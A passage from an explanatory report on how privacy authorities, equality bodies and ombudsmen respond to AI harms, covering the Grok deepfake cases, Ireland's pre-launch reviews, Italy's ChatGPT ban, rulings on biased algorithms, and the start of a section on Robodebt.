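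X replied that it had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. It also argued that its Brazilian subsidiary had no technical or legal means to control the platform. According to *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026), Brazilian courts have long rejected this kind of argument from technology companies.

Brazil's privacy authority ran its own tests of Grok and found X's fixes inadequate, whereas the Canadian office relied on the companies' written answers and public sources. On 11 February the Brazilian authorities gave X five days to prove that its safeguards were in place. They also demanded monthly figures on the posts it removed and the accounts it suspended, and threatened daily fines.

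Brazil has since given providers of AI applications new duties by decree, and planned to monitor AI-made intimate images in June and July 2026, according to a planning document from its privacy authority, the ANPD. Brazil's approach shows that a privacy authority can make demands before finishing a full investigation. X's account is hard to check because the authorities found that its replies lacked evidence.

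### The statement by 61 authorities

On 23 February 2026, 61 authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people. The enforcement working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, an international association of privacy authorities, organised it. The group's co-chairs come from Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway.

The signatories come from fewer than 61 countries. Five are Canadian, two are EU bodies, and one is the ombudsman office of the city of Buenos Aires. Queensland's privacy regulator signed, but Australia's federal one did not. The United States, where xAI is based, has no federal privacy regulator that could have signed. The main official response there has come from the states. Two attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November for harming consumers, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

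The text, which appears in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on AI-generated imagery and the protection of privacy* (2026), doesn't name Grok or any other product. It asks organisations that develop or use image generators to do four things:

- build strong safeguards against misuse, especially where children are concerned
- be open about what the system can do, what uses are acceptable and what happens to people who misuse it
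- give people an easy way to get harmful images removed, and act on requests quickly
- add extra protection for children, with information that suits their age

The statement is not legally binding on companies or on the authorities that signed it. The authorities say only that they aim to share information about their approaches, as far as their own laws allow. In an interview with Jahangir, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, contrasted this with the EU, where the law requires privacy authorities to cooperate. She still thought the statement was useful as a sign that the authorities are willing to act.

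The statement probably matters most to smaller offices. A regulator with few staff can cite it when writing to an image company to show that dozens of other regulators take the same position. The statement came after most of the investigations had begun, so it can't have prompted them.

### Where privacy law fits badly

Privacy law doesn't help if Grok makes a sexual image of an adult who doesn't exist, because the image contains nobody's personal information. An image of an invented child may be a serious crime, but a privacy authority would have little basis to act unless the developer had misused real photographs in training. In practice, it could be hard to tell whether an image shows a real person. A face that a model invents may resemble someone by accident, and an investigator can't always tell whether a user started from a photograph.

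Privacy statutes also generally don't cover people acting for purely personal reasons, which is why the companies argued that users were responsible. That argument failed for Grok because two companies ran the tool. But if a teenager uses an open-weight image model on his own computer to make fake nudes of a classmate, no company handles her photo. The police, the school or a civil court might help her, but a privacy authority would struggle to find an organisation to investigate.

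Under online safety law, Ofcom can act on illegal images whether or not they show a real person. It can require X to assess the risk of such content and fine the company up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, compared with 4 percent for the ICO. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site, or payment companies and advertisers to stop doing business with it.

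The ICO's investigation has the advantage of covering xAI as well as X, while Ofcom's covers only X. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, thought the privacy route was arguably more straightforward. Ofcom narrowed its case in October to avoid delays, and hasn't issued provisional findings after almost 11 months.

The European Commission has strong powers too, but its case was also still pending on 3 December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X had filed three annual risk reports under that act without assessing Grok in any of them. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce its existing rules. Her criticism is fair in X's case, though the ban may still help with smaller apps that the rules for very large platforms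 don't cover.

### What made the companies change Grok?

The companies say they began working on the problem on 28 December, before any office in the table had opened a case. On 7 January, the ICO announced that it had contacted them. The next day, xAI blocked the @Grok account from making sexual deepfakes of identifiable people and limited image-making through the account to paying subscribers. Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, xAI extended the block to its other versions of Grok, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) told the companies about his investigation.

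AI Forensics reported that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from over half to close to 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. Most of the fall therefore came before any privacy authority had made a recommendation or issued an order. Press coverage and public anger probably contributed more to it than formal regulation did, though the subscription requirement and a fading trend may also have contributed.

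Fear of legal trouble also seems to have mattered. X's announcement on 15 January covered only countries where undressing people with AI is illegal, according to Firstpost. A company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to limit it to those countries. X later told Brazil that a worldwide block had been in place since 20 January.

The blocks also worked less well than the companies suggested. Dias reported that six Reuters reporters submitted photos of themselves to Grok in mid and late January, and it produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. In March, X Corp. told the Canadian office that its measures had cut violations by about half, but didn't give the starting number.

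Regulators more clearly prompted some later changes. X closed the gap in its age checks because Ofcom found it. The companies promised audits and quarterly reports because Canada's commissioner asked for them. Some of xAI's newer filters may also be a response to his preliminary findings, since the companies described them in their reply. These steps will mostly make it easier to tell whether Grok's safeguards work. That is still useful, since Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June.

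## Can an office stop or change an AI product before it does harm?

By the time regulators took up the Grok case, people had already made and shared the images. Privacy authorities have two ways to act earlier. They can talk privately with a company before it launches a product, which is how Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles most AI. Or they can make the company stop using personal data while they investigate, as Italy's authority did with ChatGPT in 2023.

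### How Ireland reviews a product before launch

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU regulator for X, Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies with their main European office in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes five years of dealings with such companies. The commission calls its method a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox" that lets it influence a product's design before the product handles anyone's data.

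Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission dealt with about 180 AI products and services, including language models, recommender systems, facial recognition and age checks. AI now accounts for a quarter of its engagement with companies, and 79 percent of that AI engagement concerns generative AI, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

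The Data Protection Commission's annual report for 2025 describes several cases in enough detail to follow the steps. One concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for a user, such as comparing flight prices or booking a table.

1. The company tells the commission about its plans, or the commission asks. OpenAI gave notice of ChatGPT Agent in February 2025.
2. The company hands over its documents, chiefly the data protection impact assessment, in which it sets out the risks to people and how it will reduce them.
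3. The commission's staff ask questions. They wanted a technical demonstration of ChatGPT Agent so that they could see the safeguards OpenAI had described.
4. The commission sends its concerns and recommendations. It told OpenAI to explain the product better to users.
5. The company makes changes and launches. ChatGPT Agent reached the EU in July 2025.
6. The commission keeps monitoring the product, and sometimes requires a report on how well the safeguards work.

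The commission counted 352 engagements with multinational technology companies in 2025, 200 of which it started itself.

OpenAI made modest changes to ChatGPT Agent. It revised a help page, linked to it from the introductory screens, and added a warning that users should watch the agent because they are giving it a lot of authority. These changes affect what OpenAI tells people but don't limit what the agent can do.

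Transparency is also the most prominent issue in the commission's AI work. It came up in 72 percent of the supervision staff's decisions, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Some companies had kept quiet for reasons they thought legitimate, such as the risk that criminals who knew about a fraud detection system could find a way around it. The commission holds that telling people afterwards doesn't make up for failing to tell them before. Its other main concern was how companies use "legitimate interests" to justify training on personal data. It also pressed them to use less data and protect children.

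### What the companies changed

These are the main AI cases in the annual report. The date Meta resumed training comes from the Cross-Border Data Forum's essay *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which covers the same period.

| Product | Talks under way | Start in the EU | Changes after the commission's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's training on public Facebook and Instagram posts | By June 2024 | May 2025 | Notices to all users, a simpler objection form, more time to object, filters on the data and on the model's output |
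| Meta's use of facial recognition to find scam adverts with celebrities' faces | September 2024 | March 2025 | Clearer notices on which photos Meta uses and how long it keeps them |
| LinkedIn's training on members' data | March 2025 | Planned for November 2025 | Less data from a shorter period, stronger exclusion of under-18s, filters for sensitive content such as trade union groups |
| ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | July 2025 | Clearer explanations and warnings |
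| Etsy's customer service chatbot | March 2025 | September 2025 | A link to a help page, and stated retention periods for chats |

Meta's training is the only case in the table where the commission clearly caused a long delay. Meta stopped at the commission's request in June 2024 and waited almost a year. In the meantime the commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, which became Opinion 28/2024. LinkedIn had always planned to start in November, so the months of talks may not have delayed it.

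The LinkedIn changes probably did more for people than any of the new notices, because they reduced the data that went into the models, and a filter benefits even people who never read privacy notices.

The Data Protection Commission announced a bigger result on 4 December 2026. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages collected when users connected an AI agent to their email or messaging accounts. People who wrote to those users would also have been affected, and most would never have known. According to the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), the companies have now committed not to do this. The commission told them that such training doesn't comply with the GDPR. It is still talking to them about health data and other sensitive information, and only some have made commitments on that.

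### Italy stops ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' information to others. Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports of the exposure. On 30 March its president ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy.

The GDPR lets an authority restrict processing, temporarily or permanently, without having to show urgency. The urgency rule in this case came from the Garante's own regulations, which let the president act alone when a matter is too pressing to wait for the board. The board must then confirm the decision within 30 days.

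Besides citing the bug, the Garante objected in its order that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal ground for collecting so much of it to train the models, and did nothing to keep young children off the service. OpenAI can't run a chatbot without processing what its users type, so it blocked access from Italy.

On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to publish a proper privacy notice and stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data or have false information about them corrected or deleted. It also had to ask users their age, plan a stronger age check, and run a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

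ChatGPT came back on 28 April, four weeks after the ban. It had a new notice and a form for opting out of training, and Italian users had to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission. The Cross-Border Data Forum's essay calls this confirmation an age verification system, but a child could pass it by clicking the button.

OpenAI met the conditions for returning to Italy but, according to the Garante, never ran the required publicity campaign. The campaign was due after the service had returned, when the authority had lost most of its leverage.

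### The fine and the appeal

The Garante went on investigating for another year and a half. It then fined OpenAI €15 million in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) and ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had trained its models without first identifying a legal ground, had informed people badly, had no system for checking ages, and had ignored the order to run the first campaign.

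A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. It annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, because the Garante was no longer the right authority to issue it.

OpenAI had no recognised European base when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, the Irish commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. The Garante had opened its sanctions case three weeks earlier. It argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the recognition, and it sent Ireland only the evidence on continuing ones.

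The Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected that distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the lead authority if a company sets up its main European office before a final decision. The Garante pointed to a passage in which the Board described the issue as arising "mainly" with continuing breaches, but the judge answered that "mainly" doesn't mean "only". The judge found that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have handed it to Ireland in February 2024.

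The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. They were discussing the full judgment, published in May. Right after the ruling in March, the Garante said it couldn't decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons.

The court's reading is sensible as a general rule, since otherwise a company could face separate cases in many countries over the same conduct. But it lets a company move a case that is going badly to another country by opening an office there. It also leaves little enforcement in place over the launch of ChatGPT in Europe. By March 2026, the Italian authority was the only one there to have issued a final decision about the launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's essay.

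The ruling doesn't undo the 2023 ban, which had already had its effect. But Italy couldn't easily repeat the ban against OpenAI today. An authority that isn't the lead regulator for a company can act alone only in exceptional circumstances, when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. Its measures then apply only in its own country and last no more than three months.

### Emergency action in other countries

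Four later cases followed different legal routes.

| Case | Test for urgency | Duration | What was different afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, training Grok on X users' posts | An urgent need to protect people's rights, which the High Court has to accept | X agreed to stop in August 2024, and made this permanent in September | X could no longer use the disputed posts; Grok stayed online throughout |
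| Brazil, Meta's AI training | An imminent risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair | 2 July to 30 August 2024 | Direct notices, an easier way to object, no use of children's data for the time being |
| Italy, DeepSeek | No separate test under the GDPR | From 30 January 2025, and still in force in March 2026 | The ban has not ended |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | None, because the company agreed to the pause | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | A Korean privacy policy, a way to opt out of training |

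In Ireland, the commission used section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 against X, which lets it ask the High Court to suspend or prohibit processing. It had never used this power before, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025). X had been training Grok on its European users' public posts. It relied on legitimate interests, according to a 2024 legal note by Kelly and O'Shea, but complainants argued that its privacy policy didn't make this clear. X conceded within days, so the court never ruled on whether the need was urgent.

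X's promise covered only posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In April 2025 the commission opened a separate inquiry into the training of Grok on public posts. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, that inquiry was still under way when the commission wrote its 2025 annual report. The emergency action therefore removed one batch of data from training but did not settle whether X may train Grok on public posts in general.

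Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, objected that Meta had changed its privacy policy to allow AI training without telling people clearly, had made objecting needlessly difficult, and was including children's photos and posts. It banned the training and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day (about $9,000). Meta switched off some of its AI features in Brazil during the dispute. The ANPD lifted the ban once Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simple objection form to users and non-users, and leave out under-18s until the authority finished its case. These terms are close to the ones Ireland obtained from Meta, but Brazil got them in two months with a public order.

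DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, told Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante banned it from processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from the Italian app stores. In South Korea, the company appointed a local representative and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. It accepted the Korean privacy authority's recommendation to pause new downloads, though people who already had the app could keep using it. The authority found that the app had been sending users' prompts to a Chinese firm connected to ByteDance without the users' consent, and DeepSeek stopped this before downloads resumed.

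South Korea's approach did more to improve DeepSeek's app, while Italy's kept more people from using an app that had not improved. Neither approach restricted the model itself. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an Italian company can run the model on its own servers without sending data to China.

### Is private engagement good enough?

Dale Sunderland, one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners, has argued that early talks let his office find "red lines" before a product reaches the market. He said in May that companies have mostly accepted the office's recommendations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026). By mid-2025 it had made 97 recommendations to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and TikTok, according to the Data Protection Commission's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry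 Form* (2025).

Timing matters particularly with AI training, because one person's data can't be reliably removed from a finished model. A filter that LinkedIn adds before training therefore protects people better than findings issued three years later, as Canada's on ChatGPT were.

Critics reasonably worry that the process is closed. The commission doesn't routinely publish the impact assessments or its full recommendations, so outsiders can't tell how much a company refused to change. The December statement doesn't name the companies that wanted to train on private messages, so their users can't know whether they were affected. Private agreements also set no precedent. The Cross-Border Data Forum's essay credits the Irish and Italian interventions with real changes to AI products, but argues that only formal enforcement establishes what the rules are.

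Engagement is mostly voluntary, but the GDPR requires a company to consult its regulator if the company's own assessment shows a high risk that it can't reduce. The commission can also investigate or go to court if talks fail. Sunderland gave X as the example of a company that didn't accept the commission's advice. Without these powers, companies would have much less reason to listen.

It is harder to know whether the commission has grown too close to the companies. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, explore the same tension between roles in Norway's AI sandbox. The Irish commission entered its AI work for an international award in the innovation category, saying it wanted to show that privacy and innovation "can work hand in hand". An office that presents itself this way may find it awkward to conclude later that a product it reviewed was unlawful. But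 the commission has still been willing to act against large companies. It took X to court, and in 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of data to China.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) protects itself by stating that it has not approved the products it reviews. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* quotes its warning that engagement gives no "carte blanche or advance approval". The commission can therefore still act later, but neither the company nor the public gets a clear answer on whether the AI training is lawful.

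Early intervention can also make users wait longer for new products. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) reported on research linking the rules to later releases of language models in Europe. A delay of a few months seems justified if it keeps private messages out of training data, but not if it only adds a link to a help page.

The commission could answer much of the criticism by publishing its recommendations and the company's responses once a product is on the market, with trade secrets removed. Companies have less commercial reason for secrecy by then, and smaller developers that never get a meeting in Dublin could see what the regulator expects.

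## What can human rights bodies do about discriminatory algorithms?

Ireland's Data Protection Commission mostly asks AI companies what personal data they use and what they tell people about it. A company can answer both questions well and still run a system that disadvantages women or an ethnic minority. Human rights bodies handle that problem under equality law by examining how different groups fare. Dutch, French and Finnish bodies have all ruled against companies over biased algorithms, but only the Finnish ruling was binding.

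### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when lending software subtracts points for being male. Indirect discrimination happens when a neutral-looking rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify the rule. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that several EU directives, including those on employment and on equal access to goods and services, define indirect discrimination in similar terms. Neither kind requires an intention to discriminate.

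Whether discrimination is direct or indirect matters most for the defence. An organisation can keep a rule that disadvantages one group more than others if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The law allows far fewer defences for direct discrimination.

Suppose the city housing department's ranking tool never receives an applicant's ethnicity, but gives a lot of weight to an unbroken five-year rental record in the city. Many people in the ethnic minority moved to the city recently. The tool shortlists half of the applicants who have the record and a tenth of those who don't.

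| | Ethnic majority | Ethnic minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Applicants with the five-year record | 480 (80%) | 160 (40%) |
| Shortlisted with the record | 240 | 80 |
| Shortlisted without the record | 12 | 24 |
| Total shortlisted | 252 (42%) | 104 (26%) |

Two applicants with the same rental record have the same chance, whatever their ethnicity. But a minority applicant's overall chance is only about 60 percent of a majority applicant's, because the rental record is partly a proxy for ethnicity.

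The gap alone doesn't make the tool unlawful. The city could argue that a long local rental record shows who pays the rent on time. A human rights body would then ask whether it does, and whether references from landlords in other places would work just as well. If they would, the city has no good reason to require a local record.

Dropping the rental record might not help much either, because other inputs can have the same effect. Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, gave the example of location in an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). People from the same social background often live in the same neighbourhoods, so a system that uses location may show residents of poorer areas mostly ads for manual jobs.

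### The problem of proof

A rejected applicant rarely learns her own score, let alone how other people did, so she could never draw up the table above herself.

Under EU equality law, once a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove that it didn't discriminate. Keeping its system secret then puts the organisation at a disadvantage. Under Australia's federal discrimination acts, the complainant generally has to prove direct discrimination without this shift in the burden of proof.

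The split only helps someone who can get past the first step. Campaigners managed it against Facebook because they could run their own experiment.

### Facebook's job advertisements

Global Witness, a British campaign group, bought job ads on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Bannor said the group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral pictures and wording, and checked who had seen the ads after about a week. Men made up 90.9 percent of those who saw ads for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Women made up 78.6 percent of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

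Meta, which owns Facebook, says it doesn't let advertisers in most of Europe target job ads by gender. The gender skew came from the delivery system, which chooses who sees an ad within the audience the advertiser picked. The system estimates how likely each user is to respond, partly from past clicks, and favours those most likely to.

Small differences can become large ones this way. Suppose 3 in 100 men and 2 in 100 women would click on an ad for a mechanic, and there are equal numbers of men and women. If everyone saw the ad, women would supply 40 percent of the clicks. A system with a small budget that predicted clicks from gender alone would spend all of it on men. Women would then never see the ad, so the system would get no new clicks from them that might change its estimate.

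Bureau Clara Wichmann took the findings to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on 18 February 2025. The institute found the test results sufficient to presume discrimination, and Meta's Irish company failed to rebut the presumption. The company had acknowledged that gender can be part of the algorithm and had not refuted that this can promote stereotypes, according to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The institute said that Meta should have monitored and corrected the algorithm. It did not find age discrimination, although Global Witness had also seen differences between age groups.

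The institute called this indirect discrimination. It was arguably direct, because gender was one of the inputs, and calling it direct would have made it harder for Meta to defend the system as a way of showing people ads that interest them. That defence has some force, because most people would rather see ads they might click on, but it is much weaker for job ads than for shoe ads. A woman can't apply for a vacancy she never hears about, and her past clicks are poor evidence of whether she is qualified.

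The ruling did not bind Meta, which had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Experts told CNN that a court would have to consider the institute's findings if the campaigners sued. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer, thought the ruling could also lead to fines from the Dutch privacy authority. The campaigners had complained to the privacy authorities in the Netherlands and France as well as to the equality bodies.

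France's Défenseur des droits, an ombudsman and equality body, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to make the display of job ads non-discriminatory, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The decision was a recommendation, and Meta rejected it, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Anadolu's account of both cases a year later mentions no change to the delivery system in Europe.

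Meta had already built a remedy for the United States, as a result of settling a US Department of Justice lawsuit over discrimination in housing ads. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this remedy, which Meta calls the Variance Reduction System. For each ad for housing, jobs or credit, the system compares the people who have seen the ad with the people who were eligible to see it. If men are over-represented, the system changes how it bids for ad space so that fewer men and more women see the ad. Dotto reported that Meta had not applied these changes worldwide.

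Copying the whole system in Europe would raise a privacy problem, because it also estimates race, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data. Gender is not in that category, and Facebook already has it for most users, so the technical and privacy obstacles to fixing the gender bias that the Dutch and French bodies found look small. The more important difference between the United States and Europe is probably that the American government could take Meta to court.

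### The exam software

During the pandemic, VU Amsterdam ran online exams with Proctorio, an anti-cheating program that checked for a student's face by webcam before showing the questions. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student, repeatedly had trouble getting in. The program displayed messages such as "room too dark" or "face not found", according to DutchNews.nl (2023), and worked when she shone a lamp directly on her face.

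Pocornie complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, with help from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch non-profit. In an interim decision in December 2022, the institute presumed discrimination. Nobody disputed that she had trouble logging in, and research showed that facial recognition generally works less well on people with dark skin. The university pointed to an outside investigation of the software, but Proctorio had not published it, and the university hadn't provided other students' average login time. The institute gave the university ten weeks to disprove the suspicion, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022).

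In its final ruling on 17 October 2023, the institute instead found that the university had not discriminated against Pocornie through its software. It concluded that she had not had more problems than other students, and that her delays came from things such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses. However, it found that the university had discriminated in handling her complaint, as Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reported.

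The institute had asked for the right evidence, but it could determine only whether this student had been worse off. Proctorio might still have failed more often for dark-skinned students as a group. Finding out would require comparing login records by skin colour, which universities don't normally record. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) itself described the finding as specific to an individual case. *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, presented the ruling as an example of how hard it is to prove algorithmic discrimination.

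This ruling wasn't binding either, and because it cleared the university over the software, it gave Proctorio's maker no reason to change its product. The case was against the university, which had only used the program. This is an example of the shift in liability that Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised.

An organisation can also ask the Dutch institute to judge its own system. The dating app Breeze did so because it worried that its matching algorithm disadvantaged users with darker skin or a non-Dutch background. The institute answered in 2023 that Breeze could take steps to prevent this without discriminating. Such an answer is useful to companies that want to fix a bias but fear complaints from the users who benefit from it.

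### Credit scoring in Finland

The Finnish case was easier to prove because the lender, Svea Ekonomi, scored people on protected characteristics. It refused a man credit for an online purchase without assessing his own finances. Its statistical model used gender, age, first language and place of residence. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

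Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, an equality body despite the title, took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018 the tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if the company continued. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, describes the finding as direct multiple discrimination, meaning that several characteristics worked together against him. Svea's country manager responded by stressing that the company was committed to equality.

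The tribunal went too far in saying that nobody's ability to repay a loan can be deduced from where they live, even with statistical methods, since place of residence may well be correlated with missed payments. The better reason for the ruling is that the lender judged the man by the average behaviour of people like him when it could have looked at his own income and debts.

Finland's privacy authority, the Data Protection Ombudsman, separately ordered Svea to change how it used personal data in credit checks. It also ordered the company to tell the man how the automated system worked and what part it had played in the refusal, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

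### Advice to governments

Human rights bodies also try to change the law. In May 2021, at the end of a three-year project on technology, the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed an AI Safety Commissioner. This independent statutory office would have helped existing regulators build technical skill, monitored how organisations used AI, advised the government and published guidance. Its proposed functions did not include fining companies.

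No Australian government has created the office the commission proposed in 2021. The AI Safety Institute does part of the same work, but it is not an independent office. The planned regulator for frontier companies would have stronger powers than the commission asked for, but discrimination is not its main focus. It is unclear how much the proposal influenced either body.

New Zealand's commission made a broader set of proposals on 7 August 2026. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) treats AI as infrastructure, like roads or power lines, which a country plans decades ahead and for the public good. It bases its approach on human rights law and on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. It makes two central recommendations to the government:

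- a national digital infrastructure strategy, with one point of accountability for developing it
- a national method for assessing and reducing the risks of AI, which would cover companies as well as public bodies, with funding for the commission to play a leading part

The commission also called for a register of algorithms in the public sector, a system for reporting harm from AI, an AI safety institute and urgent legislation on sexual deepfakes. Of these, the register and the reporting system would help most with the problem of proof. A register would let people know that an agency uses an algorithm, and pooled reports could show a pattern that a single complainant, such as Pocornie, cannot.

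The treaty supports claims that privacy law mostly doesn't. The commission wants the government to recognise Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori decide how others collect and use data about their communities, language and culture. A privacy commissioner protects identifiable individuals, so old recordings in te reo Māori (the Māori language) that name nobody living may fall outside that mandate. The commission's Indigenous rights partner, Dayle Takitimu, argues that the Crown must by law engage with Māori in decisions about AI. She relies on a High Court ruling that officials must respect the treaty when they use a statutory power that affects Māori interests, even if the statute doesn't mention the treaty. Her argument concerns the Crown's duties, so it would do little about a foreign company that trains a model on Māori text.

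The government doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the commission's proposals by early December 2026. The commission published them a few months before a general election, and the opposition Labour Party promised an Office of AI and an online safety regulator in September, according to *AI ON OUR TERMS* (Tukaki, 2026). Labour's plan resembles the commission's request for a single point of accountability, but it was a campaign promise. The commission's long list of proposals may also make it easier for ministers to pick a few and ignore the rest.

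Other bodies give similar advice. In June 2026, France's national human rights commission, which is separate from the Défenseur des droits, unanimously adopted an opinion on the design of digital services (CNCDH's *Avis pour une conception des services numériques respectueuse des droits humains* (2026)). Ontario's human rights commission wrote its AI principles with the province's privacy commissioner.

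### What equality law adds to privacy law

Finland's privacy authority ordered Svea to explain its scoring and handle data differently, while its equality tribunal ordered the company to stop scoring people by sex and language. A lender that fully explained a sexist formula to its customers would meet many of privacy law's transparency requirements.

The two areas of law overlap. The Dutch institute noted in the Facebook case that the GDPR requires companies to use data fairly and without discriminating, so a privacy authority could have acted on the same evidence. But the privacy cases against OpenAI and xAI concerned consent, purpose and safeguards, and did not require the offices to compare how different groups fared. Equality bodies routinely make that comparison. They can also act on a complaint from an organisation such as Bureau Clara Wichmann, so a case can proceed without a woman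 who can prove which job ad she missed.

An equality body and a privacy authority could do more about discriminatory algorithms together than either could alone. The equality body is well placed to find the discrimination, and a European privacy authority can order changes and impose a large fine. But the privacy authority would have to take up the equality body's finding, and it has no general duty to do so.

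### Where human rights bodies are weakest

The most obvious weakness of human rights bodies is their lack of power. Meta could reject two rulings about the same algorithm without penalty from the offices that made them. Publicity puts less pressure on a company of that size than on a university or a lender with local customers.

Lack of evidence may be a bigger problem, because it limits which cases reach a ruling. Facebook was unusually easy to test, since anyone can buy an ad there and see who received it. To test a bank's scoring software, an outsider would have to submit many matched fake applications, which is slow and may break the bank's rules. Article 77 of the EU AI Act should eventually help by giving rights bodies access to documents about such systems. But documents written by the developer may not show how the software treats a particular bank's customers.

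Equality law also offers little protection against random errors, such as those the housing tool might make. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and about AI that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The first case fits equality law closely, but the workers in the second have an equality claim only if the software flags some protected group more often than others.

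## What can ombudsman offices do about automated government decisions?

An ombudsman can take up a single wrong decision by a public agency and ask whether the agency followed the law, listened to the person and gave proper reasons. Unlike an equality body, it doesn't have to compare how software treats different groups. The best-known tests of this power are Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands. Ombudsmen in both countries reported in 2017, but neither government gave way until late 2019.

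### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a system that Australia's Department of Human Services used from 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. People on benefits had to report their earnings each fortnight, because the benefit fell as earnings rose. The tax office held only their total earnings from each employer. The department's software compared the two records and, if they didn't match, the department asked the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, or accepted the tax office's figure, the software spread the total evenly over the period of employment and recalculated the benefit.

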